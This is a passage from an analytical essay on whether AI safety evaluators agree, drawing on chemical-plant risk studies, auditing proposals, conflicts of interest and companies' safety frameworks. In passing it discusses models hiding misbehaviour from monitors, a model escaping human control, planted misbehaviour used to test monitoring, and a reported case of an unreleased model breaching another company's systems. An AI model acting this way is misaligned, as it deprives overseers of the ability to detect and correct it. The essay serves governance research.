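According to Huang and colleagues, the assessors disagreed mostly where documents described a control but the project contained no artefact to inspect, such as a configuration file or a scan report. For example, the documents might say that developers scan the code for vulnerabilities, although no setting makes the scan run automatically. The only two-level gap was in the scores for vulnerability scanning at KServe, which were 0 and 2.

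This explanation is plausible, but the scores support it only weakly. For three of the controls, the assessors could use only technical files. They agreed on two of these for both projects, but disagreed both times about checksums, which let users detect tampering with a released file. They therefore agreed in four cases out of six, compared with 14 out of 24 for the controls where written documents also counted as evidence. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

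Huang and colleagues think the disagreements are unlikely to affect the final ratings much, since nearly all the differing scores were one level apart. But the framework gives an attack the highest feasibility rating whenever a core defence scores 0, and seven of the 12 disagreements were between a 0 and a higher score.

When the evidence remained ambiguous, the assessors chose the lower score. This rule should help assessors agree, but it means the scores partly measure documentation instead of security. A company with strong protections and poor records would get a 0. The assessors scored only the controls that they could check from public files. Many of the other 47 controls depend on material that organisations keep private, such as supplier reviews and records of emergency exercises, and assessors might agree even less on those.

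### When the document is the answer

Coders in a benchmark audit also worked from documents, but they agreed much more. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two outside coders read the published descriptions of 11 AI benchmarks. The coders scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on whether it measured each of eight properties, such as how well a model clarifies a vague request. They had to support every score above 0 with a quotation and a page number. They agreed on 92% of the 88 scores, with a kappa of 0.85.

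The most likely reason is that the documents were enough to answer the question. If a benchmark's own paper doesn't describe scoring a property, the benchmark probably doesn't score it, whereas a security document is only a sign that a control exists. Many items on a reporting checklist resemble those in the audit, so two readers should nearly always agree on whether an evaluator's report gives the number of attempts per puzzle. They would find it much harder to decide whether a company had kept a promise that it "may consider" pausing development.

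Other differences between the studies could explain some of the gap. The audit's coders had three levels instead of four, and Vishwarupe and colleagues had trained them and tightened two ambiguous definitions after a trial run. None of the 11 benchmarks measured whether a model's answers help users check them, which probably gave the coders 11 easy matches. They agreed least on the clarification of vague requests (kappa 0.577), because they had to decide whether a benchmark measured this deliberately or only touched on it. The coders judged papers, so the high kappa doesn't show that evaluators could agree as well about how models behave.

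### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Chemical safety analysts often have to judge events so rare that they never expect to see one. In the ASSURANCE project, which the European Union funded from 1998 to 2001, seven teams independently analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

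Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report that the seven teams received the same documents and could visit the site and question the staff. Each team then used its own methods, so they shared most of the evidence but no guideline. Six teams estimated how often each of 11 specified accidents would happen, though some left out one or two. The seventh only counted how many safety barriers would have to fail for an accident to happen.

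The estimates differed widely. For a 10-inch pipe, the highest was 20,000 times the lowest. The coordinators looked for the reasons and found that one team had considered 10 metres of pipe and others 800 or 900, and that one had assumed the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. The coordinators then specified details such as pipe lengths and hours of use, and the teams calculated again.

| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After sharing these details |
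|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| The arm for unloading ships breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| The arm for unloading trucks breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Across all 11 accidents, the median ratio fell from about 150 to 44. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as roughly a factor of 10 to 100, except for the arm for unloading trucks. This understates the spread, because three other accidents in their results also had ratios above 200. The gap for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

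The estimates for the truck arm stayed far apart mainly because one team divided the accident into four possible causes but could find failure data for only one. Its guesses about the other three dominated its total. Teams also used different databases of equipment failures, or took different numbers from the same database. They also disagreed about what they were estimating. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once, while others assumed that the concrete wall around the tank would hold.

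Lauridsen and colleagues call this variation "operational" uncertainty, which comes from analysts' choices and circumstances rather than from gaps in the field's knowledge. Analysts may not notice how much their choices matter. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the teams' own margins of error were much narrower than the spread between teams, so anyone who read only one team's report would have been far too confident in it.

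The teams agreed better on some other questions. The six that gave numbers largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. All the teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population found that it exceeded a Dutch standard, but this was easy to judge because the coordinators had invented a dense population close to the plant. The standard allowed an accident affecting 10 people once in 100,000 years, and the teams' estimates for that frequency ranged from 20 to 2,000 people.

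A planner deciding where to allow houses would have had more trouble, because one team estimated that a ruptured pressurised tank could kill people up to 570 metres away and another estimated 3,800 metres.

### When nobody learns who was right

After the teams had shared their inputs, their estimates for the rupture of a pressurised tank still ranged from about once in 77,000 years to once in 2.5 million years. If a regulator watched 1,000 similar plants for ten years, the most pessimistic team would expect 0.13 ruptures and the most optimistic 0.004. The chance of seeing no ruptures would be about 88% under the most pessimistic estimate and 99.6% under the most optimistic, so ten years without a rupture would hardly help the regulator choose between them.

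Feedback can also exist without reaching the people who need it. The teams' estimates of how often the arm that unloads ships would fail differed by a factor of 615, and the highest was once in 125 years. Over 10,000 years of combined operation, the estimates imply anything from 0.13 to 80 failures, a range that good records from enough terminals would quickly narrow.

The same teams agreed much more closely where established physics constrained their answers. Their estimates of how fast ammonia would escape from a broken refrigerated pipe differed by a factor of only two or three. For ammonia spilling from a ship onto water, which scientists understood poorly, their estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. In the least favourable weather, their estimates of how far away the cloud could kill people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Because the same analysts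 made both sets of estimates, the comparison suggests that established physics helped them agree, but the gap may also reflect that a spill on water is more complicated than a broken pipe.

AI evaluators should get more feedback than ammonia analysts on some questions, because people use a popular model so often. A model that misbehaves in one conversation in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of 1,000 conversations, but after release it would misbehave in about 100 of every 100 million. Evaluators could learn from these cases if somebody recognised and reported them, which is less likely if the model hides its misbehaviour. Evaluators would have no such record for a harm as rare as a biological attack. If the developer holds Osprey back, nobody finds out whether releasing it would have been safe, so evaluators who are too cautious may never learn of their mistake.

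### Letting auditors in

Greater access for outsiders would make more claims inspectable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors see confidential material such as the inner workings of models, records of training and of company decisions, and interviews with staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves:

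- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for the most capable AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and covers the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

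The levels would help readers avoid comparing an audit based on confidential records with one based mostly on what the company said. But they don't measure agreement, and two AAL-2 audits of the same company could reach opposite conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process in which auditors still choose their own methods and criteria. That seems sensible for accuracy, but it leaves auditors to make many of the choices on which Osprey's evaluators differed.

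Auditors currently get much less access than this. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, outside evaluators lack the time and model access they need to test rigorously. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Evaluators who see only the final version of a model can't assess what it did inside the company before release, or how well the company was monitoring it. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, since it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself.

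On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. It presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers that plausible and welcomes the agreements, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

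Developers have good reason to protect their trade secrets and security, and evaluators have good reason to hide their test questions from the companies whose models they test. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that evaluations must protect the privacy of both. A secret test can be better evidence about a model, but its results are harder to verify because other evaluators can't easily inspect or repeat it.

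#### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. An auditor who may open every file still has to decide which ones to open and how to interpret them. Suppose the institute and the consultancy both get on-site access at Osprey's developer. The institute reads the training logs, and the consultancy interviews the security staff. Each learns more about Osprey than the 200 puzzles could reveal, but they might disagree more than before because they have seen different things. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a whole system adds many more sources of variance.

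The ASSURANCE teams had this problem even though they had the same documents and the same chance to question the staff. Comparing their assumptions item by item and then recalculating helped. AI auditors could do the equivalent by recording which evidence they used, exchanging these records after reaching their own conclusions, and finding out which differences in evidence explained their disagreements.

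A proposal from the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind the AEF-1 standard, would allow something similar. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ. If companies did this, researchers would finally have data on how consistently evaluators judge the same developer.

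High agreement in such data would be reassuring only if the evaluators were independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules for missing past consulting and pending job offers. He also thinks AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access if its report is harsh. If every evaluator has this fear, their reports may agree because they are all too lenient.

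### What checkable items leave out

Making evaluations easier to check could also draw attention away from the most important risks, because evaluators have limited time and a question with a clear answer is easier to finish and defend. Developers may respond to the same incentive. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops capturing what matters once it becomes a target. Their example is Devin, an AI programmer that scored impressively on a software benchmark but was slow and error-prone when people tried it. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and argues that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies.

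Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that a checkable score can miss what matters because a model's behaviour in use also depends on the software around it, the people using it and the supervision it gets. They imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies. The second is probably safer, but a test of the model alone would give both the same score, and evaluators could agree perfectly on that score.

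An overall agreement figure can hide this problem. Suppose evaluators agree 95% of the time on a guideline's 18 easily checked items and half the time on its two difficult ones. Overall agreement is 90.5%. Adding 20 more easy items raises it to almost 93%, although evaluators agree no more often on the difficult ones.

This is a good reason to report agreement on difficult items separately, but a weaker reason to drop the easy ones. If a developer never ran the hacking test or left Osprey's weights unprotected, evaluators need to know that before they consider anything subtler. Checking the easy items would take up a small part of a 20-day evaluation, but SecureBio had only four days to test Astra, and an evaluator with so little time might have to choose between completing a checklist and running another experiment.

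Evaluators can also replace part of an uncheckable claim with one they can test. They can't verify that Osprey would never misbehave when deployed, but they can make a copy of it misbehave and see whether the developer's monitoring catches it. Two evaluators who use the same planted cases should agree closely on how many the monitoring caught. They might still disagree about how closely those cases resemble what Osprey would do on its own.

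## How stakes change agreement

Suppose the institute and the consultancy also agree that there is a 10% probability that Osprey is dangerous. The institute could still advise the developer to withhold the model while the consultancy advises releasing it, because they may disagree about how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or withhold a safe one.

Call the probability of danger *p*. Let L be the cost of wrongly releasing a dangerous model and C the cost of wrongly withholding a safe one. Releasing is a mistake only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is *p*L. Withholding is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)C. An evaluator who wants the lower expected cost should withhold the model when *p*L is greater than (1 − *p*)C, which rearranges to:

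*p* > C / (C + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to C. If the institute thinks a wrong release is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal, its threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the consultancy thinks it is five times as bad, its threshold is 1/6, or about 16.7%. Osprey, at 10%, falls between the two thresholds.

### Ten models

Suppose the two evaluators judge ten models and agree that the models' probabilities of being dangerous are 0.01, 0.03, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. The table shows which models they disagree about releasing, first with their original ratios and then after one or both decide that a wrong release would be ten times worse than they had thought.

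| Who multiplies L by ten | Institute's threshold | Consultancy's threshold | Models they split on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.048 | 0.167 | Four (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Both | 0.005 | 0.020 | One (0.01) |
| Only the institute | 0.005 | 0.167 | Six (0.01 to 0.15) |
| Only the consultancy | 0.048 | 0.020 | One (0.03) |

Higher stakes can therefore raise or lower agreement, depending mostly on whether evaluators see the stakes the same way. Two evaluators' judgements move further apart if only the more cautious one becomes more worried, but may end up closer together if only the less cautious one does.

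When both evaluators become more worried, they agree more often because they withhold nearly every model. The institute now withholds all ten and the consultancy withholds nine, so raw agreement rises from 60% to 90% while kappa falls from about 0.29 to 0.

The improvement also depends on which models the evaluators judge. If every probability were a tenth as large, they would disagree on two models (0.05 and 0.08) at first, and on four after both multiplied L by ten. Higher stakes lower both thresholds, and agreement falls if more models lie between the new thresholds than between the old ones. So when most models are probably safe, higher stakes could easily produce more disagreement, even among evaluators who agree on the stakes.

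### What the example assumes

The biggest assumption is that the evaluators agree on the probabilities. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* points out that leading AI experts disagree widely about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Evaluators asked about one model and one kind of attack should agree more closely, but the ammonia analysts also had a narrow question, and their estimates still differed by large factors.

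Such differences matter more when the stakes are high. Suppose one evaluator puts the probability of danger at 0.2% and another at 2%. With a shared threshold of 4.8%, both would release the model, and nobody would notice that their estimates differed tenfold. If higher stakes lowered the threshold to 0.5%, only the first would release it. To agree about a potential catastrophe, evaluators have to agree about small probabilities, for which they have the least evidence.

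Disagreement about probabilities can also produce the same decisions as disagreement about how much a mistake matters. Suppose the consultancy adopted the institute's ratio of 20 but thought the odds of danger for every model were only a quarter of what the institute thought. For a model that the institute put at 0.10, the consultancy's odds would be 1 to 36 instead of 1 to 9. The consultancy would then release and withhold the same models as it did with a ratio of five. A regulator who saw only the decisions couldn't tell which kind of disagreement lay behind them. Aducanumab presents the same problem, since the FDA could have been more optimistic than the EMA about the drug or more willing to be wrong about it.

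The example also allows only two options, although developers usually have others, such as releasing a model with extra safeguards. And it treats L and C as known amounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to explaining in its Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. This means roughly comparing C with L, and another company could do so just as honestly and get a different answer. Anthropic also acknowledges that when developers are asked for a strong safety argument instead of a fixed test, one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

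### What the evaluator stands to lose

So far, L and C have represented losses to society. The evaluator also faces losses of its own, which can change its advice without changing its beliefs about the model.

Suppose an evaluator would lose its next contract, worth 1 unit, if it gave an unwelcome verdict, even a correct one, and would lose 4 units of reputation if it approved a dangerous model. An evaluator who cared only about its own interests would then advise withholding the model only if 4*p* were greater than 1, so only if the probability were above 0.25. Two such evaluators would agree on all ten models, but they would approve the five with probabilities from 0.06 to 0.20, which the institute's original threshold would have stopped.

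No evaluator is likely to be that cynical, but evaluators do depend on the companies they assess for much of what they need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

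Payment is the most obvious source of conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, announced in September 2026, is the consulting firm Accenture, which also works with Anthropic to promote its tools to other companies. According to NPR, neither company addressed this in its press release. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare the general danger to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. They also worry about assessors who own shares in an AI company or later take a job there.

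They propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of what each invests in general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

Such a fund would probably weaken the link between a harsh report and a lost contract, but it would do less about evaluators' reliance on companies for access. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it disclosed that working with unreleased models and using companies' products for free give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. It also works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and some of the people on the evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. A fund can't do much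 about such ties in a field with a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

Governments could regulate evaluations instead. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. A more modest California bill, described by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, would create a public list of enrolled AI auditors and set requirements meant to prevent conflicts of interest.

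How a conflict of interest affects consistency depends on whether evaluators share it. If the consultancy depends on Osprey's developer for work and the institute depends on a government, their interests will tend to lead them to different judgements. Ending the consultancy's dependence should then make their advice more consistent and more accurate. If both depend on the developer, ending that dependence could make them agree less, and a regulator who tracked only agreement would think the reform had failed.

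#### Developers judging themselves

Developers have even more at stake because they make most of the final decisions about their own models. Testing takes time while competitors release products. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4.

A strict safety framework can add to the pressure. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The policy was meant to make dangerous findings harder to ignore, but Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached the threshold. They say this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy in 2026. Anthropic's admission doesn't show that anyone there let the incentive affect a verdict, but it is fairly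 good evidence that the incentive existed, because a company has little reason to invent one.

### Judging risk relative to competitors

A company's stakes also depend on what its competitors have already released. Suppose a rival sells a model with weaker safeguards that can do most of what Osprey can, and that model already makes three quarters of the possible harm available. Releasing Osprey then adds only the remaining quarter, so an evaluator whose ratio of L to C was 20 should use a ratio of five. The threshold rises from 0.048 to 0.167, which makes Osprey acceptable even though the estimate for it is still 10%.

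Several companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, analysed these clauses for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. They found at least six companies whose frameworks, as they stood in October 2025, referred to competitors' models explicitly or by implication:

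- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
- OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. It would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it, and stay more protective than the other developer.
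- Google DeepMind might relax its security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.
- Meta's critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model".
- Microsoft's and Amazon's baselines, the tools already available, could include competitors' models.

Anthropic makes the fullest case for taking competitors into account in its current policy. It argues that the risk to the world depends on every developer, so if one pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. In the formula, a competitor's recklessness lowers L, because holding back prevents less harm, and raises C, because falling behind itself harms safety. Williams and colleagues agree that it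 seems reasonable at first sight for a company to drop safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer.

Their objection is that a company can rarely know this. It would have to establish that the other model is as capable, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Companies already find it hard to assess their own models, and they keep some safeguards confidential. A company under commercial pressure may also be biased towards judging its rival reckless.

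A second model can add risk even when the assessment of the rival's model is correct. The risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely and the other two questionable. Other risks grow with the number of users. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault will reach people the first one didn't. And if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%.

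Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If ten companies in turn each raised total risk by 3%, which each might reasonably call small, the total would rise by about a third. Williams and colleagues also fear that one company could abandon a safeguard and the rest would quickly follow. They note that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

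These objections seem stronger against the clauses as written than against the idea behind them. OpenAI's conditions would prevent much of the harm if the company could meet them, but the requirement to "rigorously confirm" depends on information about a competitor, which that competitor has good reasons to withhold. Williams and Freund, writing after Anthropic's rewrite, accept that the collective problem is real.

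The clauses can make companies' decisions either less or more consistent. Two companies with identical thresholds and test results could make different decisions because one thinks a third company's safeguards are weak and the other doesn't. But once both have decided to match the third company, their decisions should converge on the standard of the least careful developer.

Anthropic now also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this, but they point out that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

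Some of the resulting anger was about what the old policy had seemed to promise. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it would pause regardless. Readers of the same policy had therefore disagreed about how binding it was, largely because of a clause about competitors.

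### Acting before the evidence settles the question

A company that doesn't know whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous anyway. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

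The evidence was mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside specialists thought it could greatly help people such as graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found that it gave wrong details, which could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

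Two careful evaluators could read all this and disagree about whether the model had reached High. OpenAI did not wait because its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement since then might look minor, but together they could take a model past it. GovAI has the same worry about competitor clauses, except that the small steps there are in safeguards rather than capabilities. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought releasing the model without the extra protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". These protections included refusing prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review.

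Evaluators can agree on such a precaution while disagreeing about the rating, as with Anthropic's ASL-3 protections. The threshold formula shows why. Let C now measure how bad it is to add safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, and L how bad it is to leave them off a model that does. If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%, so an evaluator who thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has reached High and one who thinks there is a 60% chance would both add the safeguards.

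OpenAI soon made the approach routine. When it released gpt-5-thinking, a version of its next main model, it said it had treated the model as High in biology on the same grounds. By December 2025, the company was planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a high risk, according to Coulton (2025) in *OpenAI*. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the treatment of ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers.

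The praise seems deserved, but precaution makes the label less informative. "High" can now mean that OpenAI thinks a model has reached the threshold or only that it can't rule this out. An outsider comparing OpenAI's label with a rival's would need to know which meaning applies. If a company treats every new model as High, the label also can't be used to tell them apart.

Precaution helps only if the safeguards work, and that can be harder to check than the model's label. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* criticizes OpenAI for not stating whether it had implemented the security controls its framework requires for High models, and adds that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that it had.

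#### When precaution is expensive

The protections for ChatGPT agent didn't stop OpenAI from selling it, but the precautions for Astra disrupted the company's work much more. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided on preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached Critical, OpenAI's highest level, in hacking. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and left many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. It estimated that its expanded monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the workloads being monitored.

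OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The later judgement therefore matched the precautionary one. This is mildly encouraging, but the same company made both judgements, and a single case can't show how often its early warnings are right. It is also unclear how much OpenAI would have slowed down for the preliminary evidence alone, since the company gave the Hugging Face breach as another reason. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its whole framework in response to the breach.

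Evaluators are less likely to agree on a precaution when L is only four times C. The threshold is then 20%, so the evaluators who put the probability at 5% and 60% are again on opposite sides of it.

### Do higher stakes bring more care?

No study seems to have tested whether higher stakes make AI evaluators take more care, or whether taking more care makes them agree more, so the evidence is indirect. People often assume both, and so expect evaluators to agree more when the stakes are higher.

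The evidence is mixed on whether high stakes make evaluators more careful. OpenAI gathered more evidence about Astra and spent heavily on monitoring once it thought the model might be Critical. But SecureBio had to narrow its assessment of the same model for lack of time, and Anthropic's old thresholds gave the company a reason to avoid an unwelcome finding. High stakes for the public seem to make evaluators more careful mainly when they have enough time and their findings won't hurt their own interests.

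The second step is weaker. Care should remove disagreements that come from haste, such as a misread transcript or a wrong setting, but not those that come from weighing the same mistake differently. The institute and the consultancy in the ten-model example still disagreed about four models, even though their probabilities matched exactly and more care could not have brought them closer. The three psychiatrists disagreed at least as much about suicide and psychosis as about less dangerous subjects, and it is hard to believe they took suicide less seriously. The FDA and the EMA also had strong reasons to be careful about aducanumab, yet they reached different decisions.

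High stakes can also lead evaluators to agree without judging carefully. If an evaluator will be blamed for approving a dangerous model, but nobody will find out if it rejects a safe one, the easiest course is to reject anything doubtful. If all evaluators did this, they would agree very often, but a developer would learn little about which of its models were safe.

The randomised trial of guidelines could be extended to test the assumption. Researchers would tell half of the evaluators that the developer plans to give each model to 1,000 approved users, and tell the other half that the number is 100 million. Everyone would estimate the probability that each model has a specified dangerous skill, which doesn't depend on the number of users, and then decide whether to release the model. If higher stakes bring useful care, the second group's probabilities should be closer together and closer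 to the truth. If higher stakes only change how much risk evaluators will accept, the probabilities will be just as scattered and only the decisions will change. However, imaginary users may not make evaluators as careful as real ones do, so a result showing no extra care would be hard to interpret.
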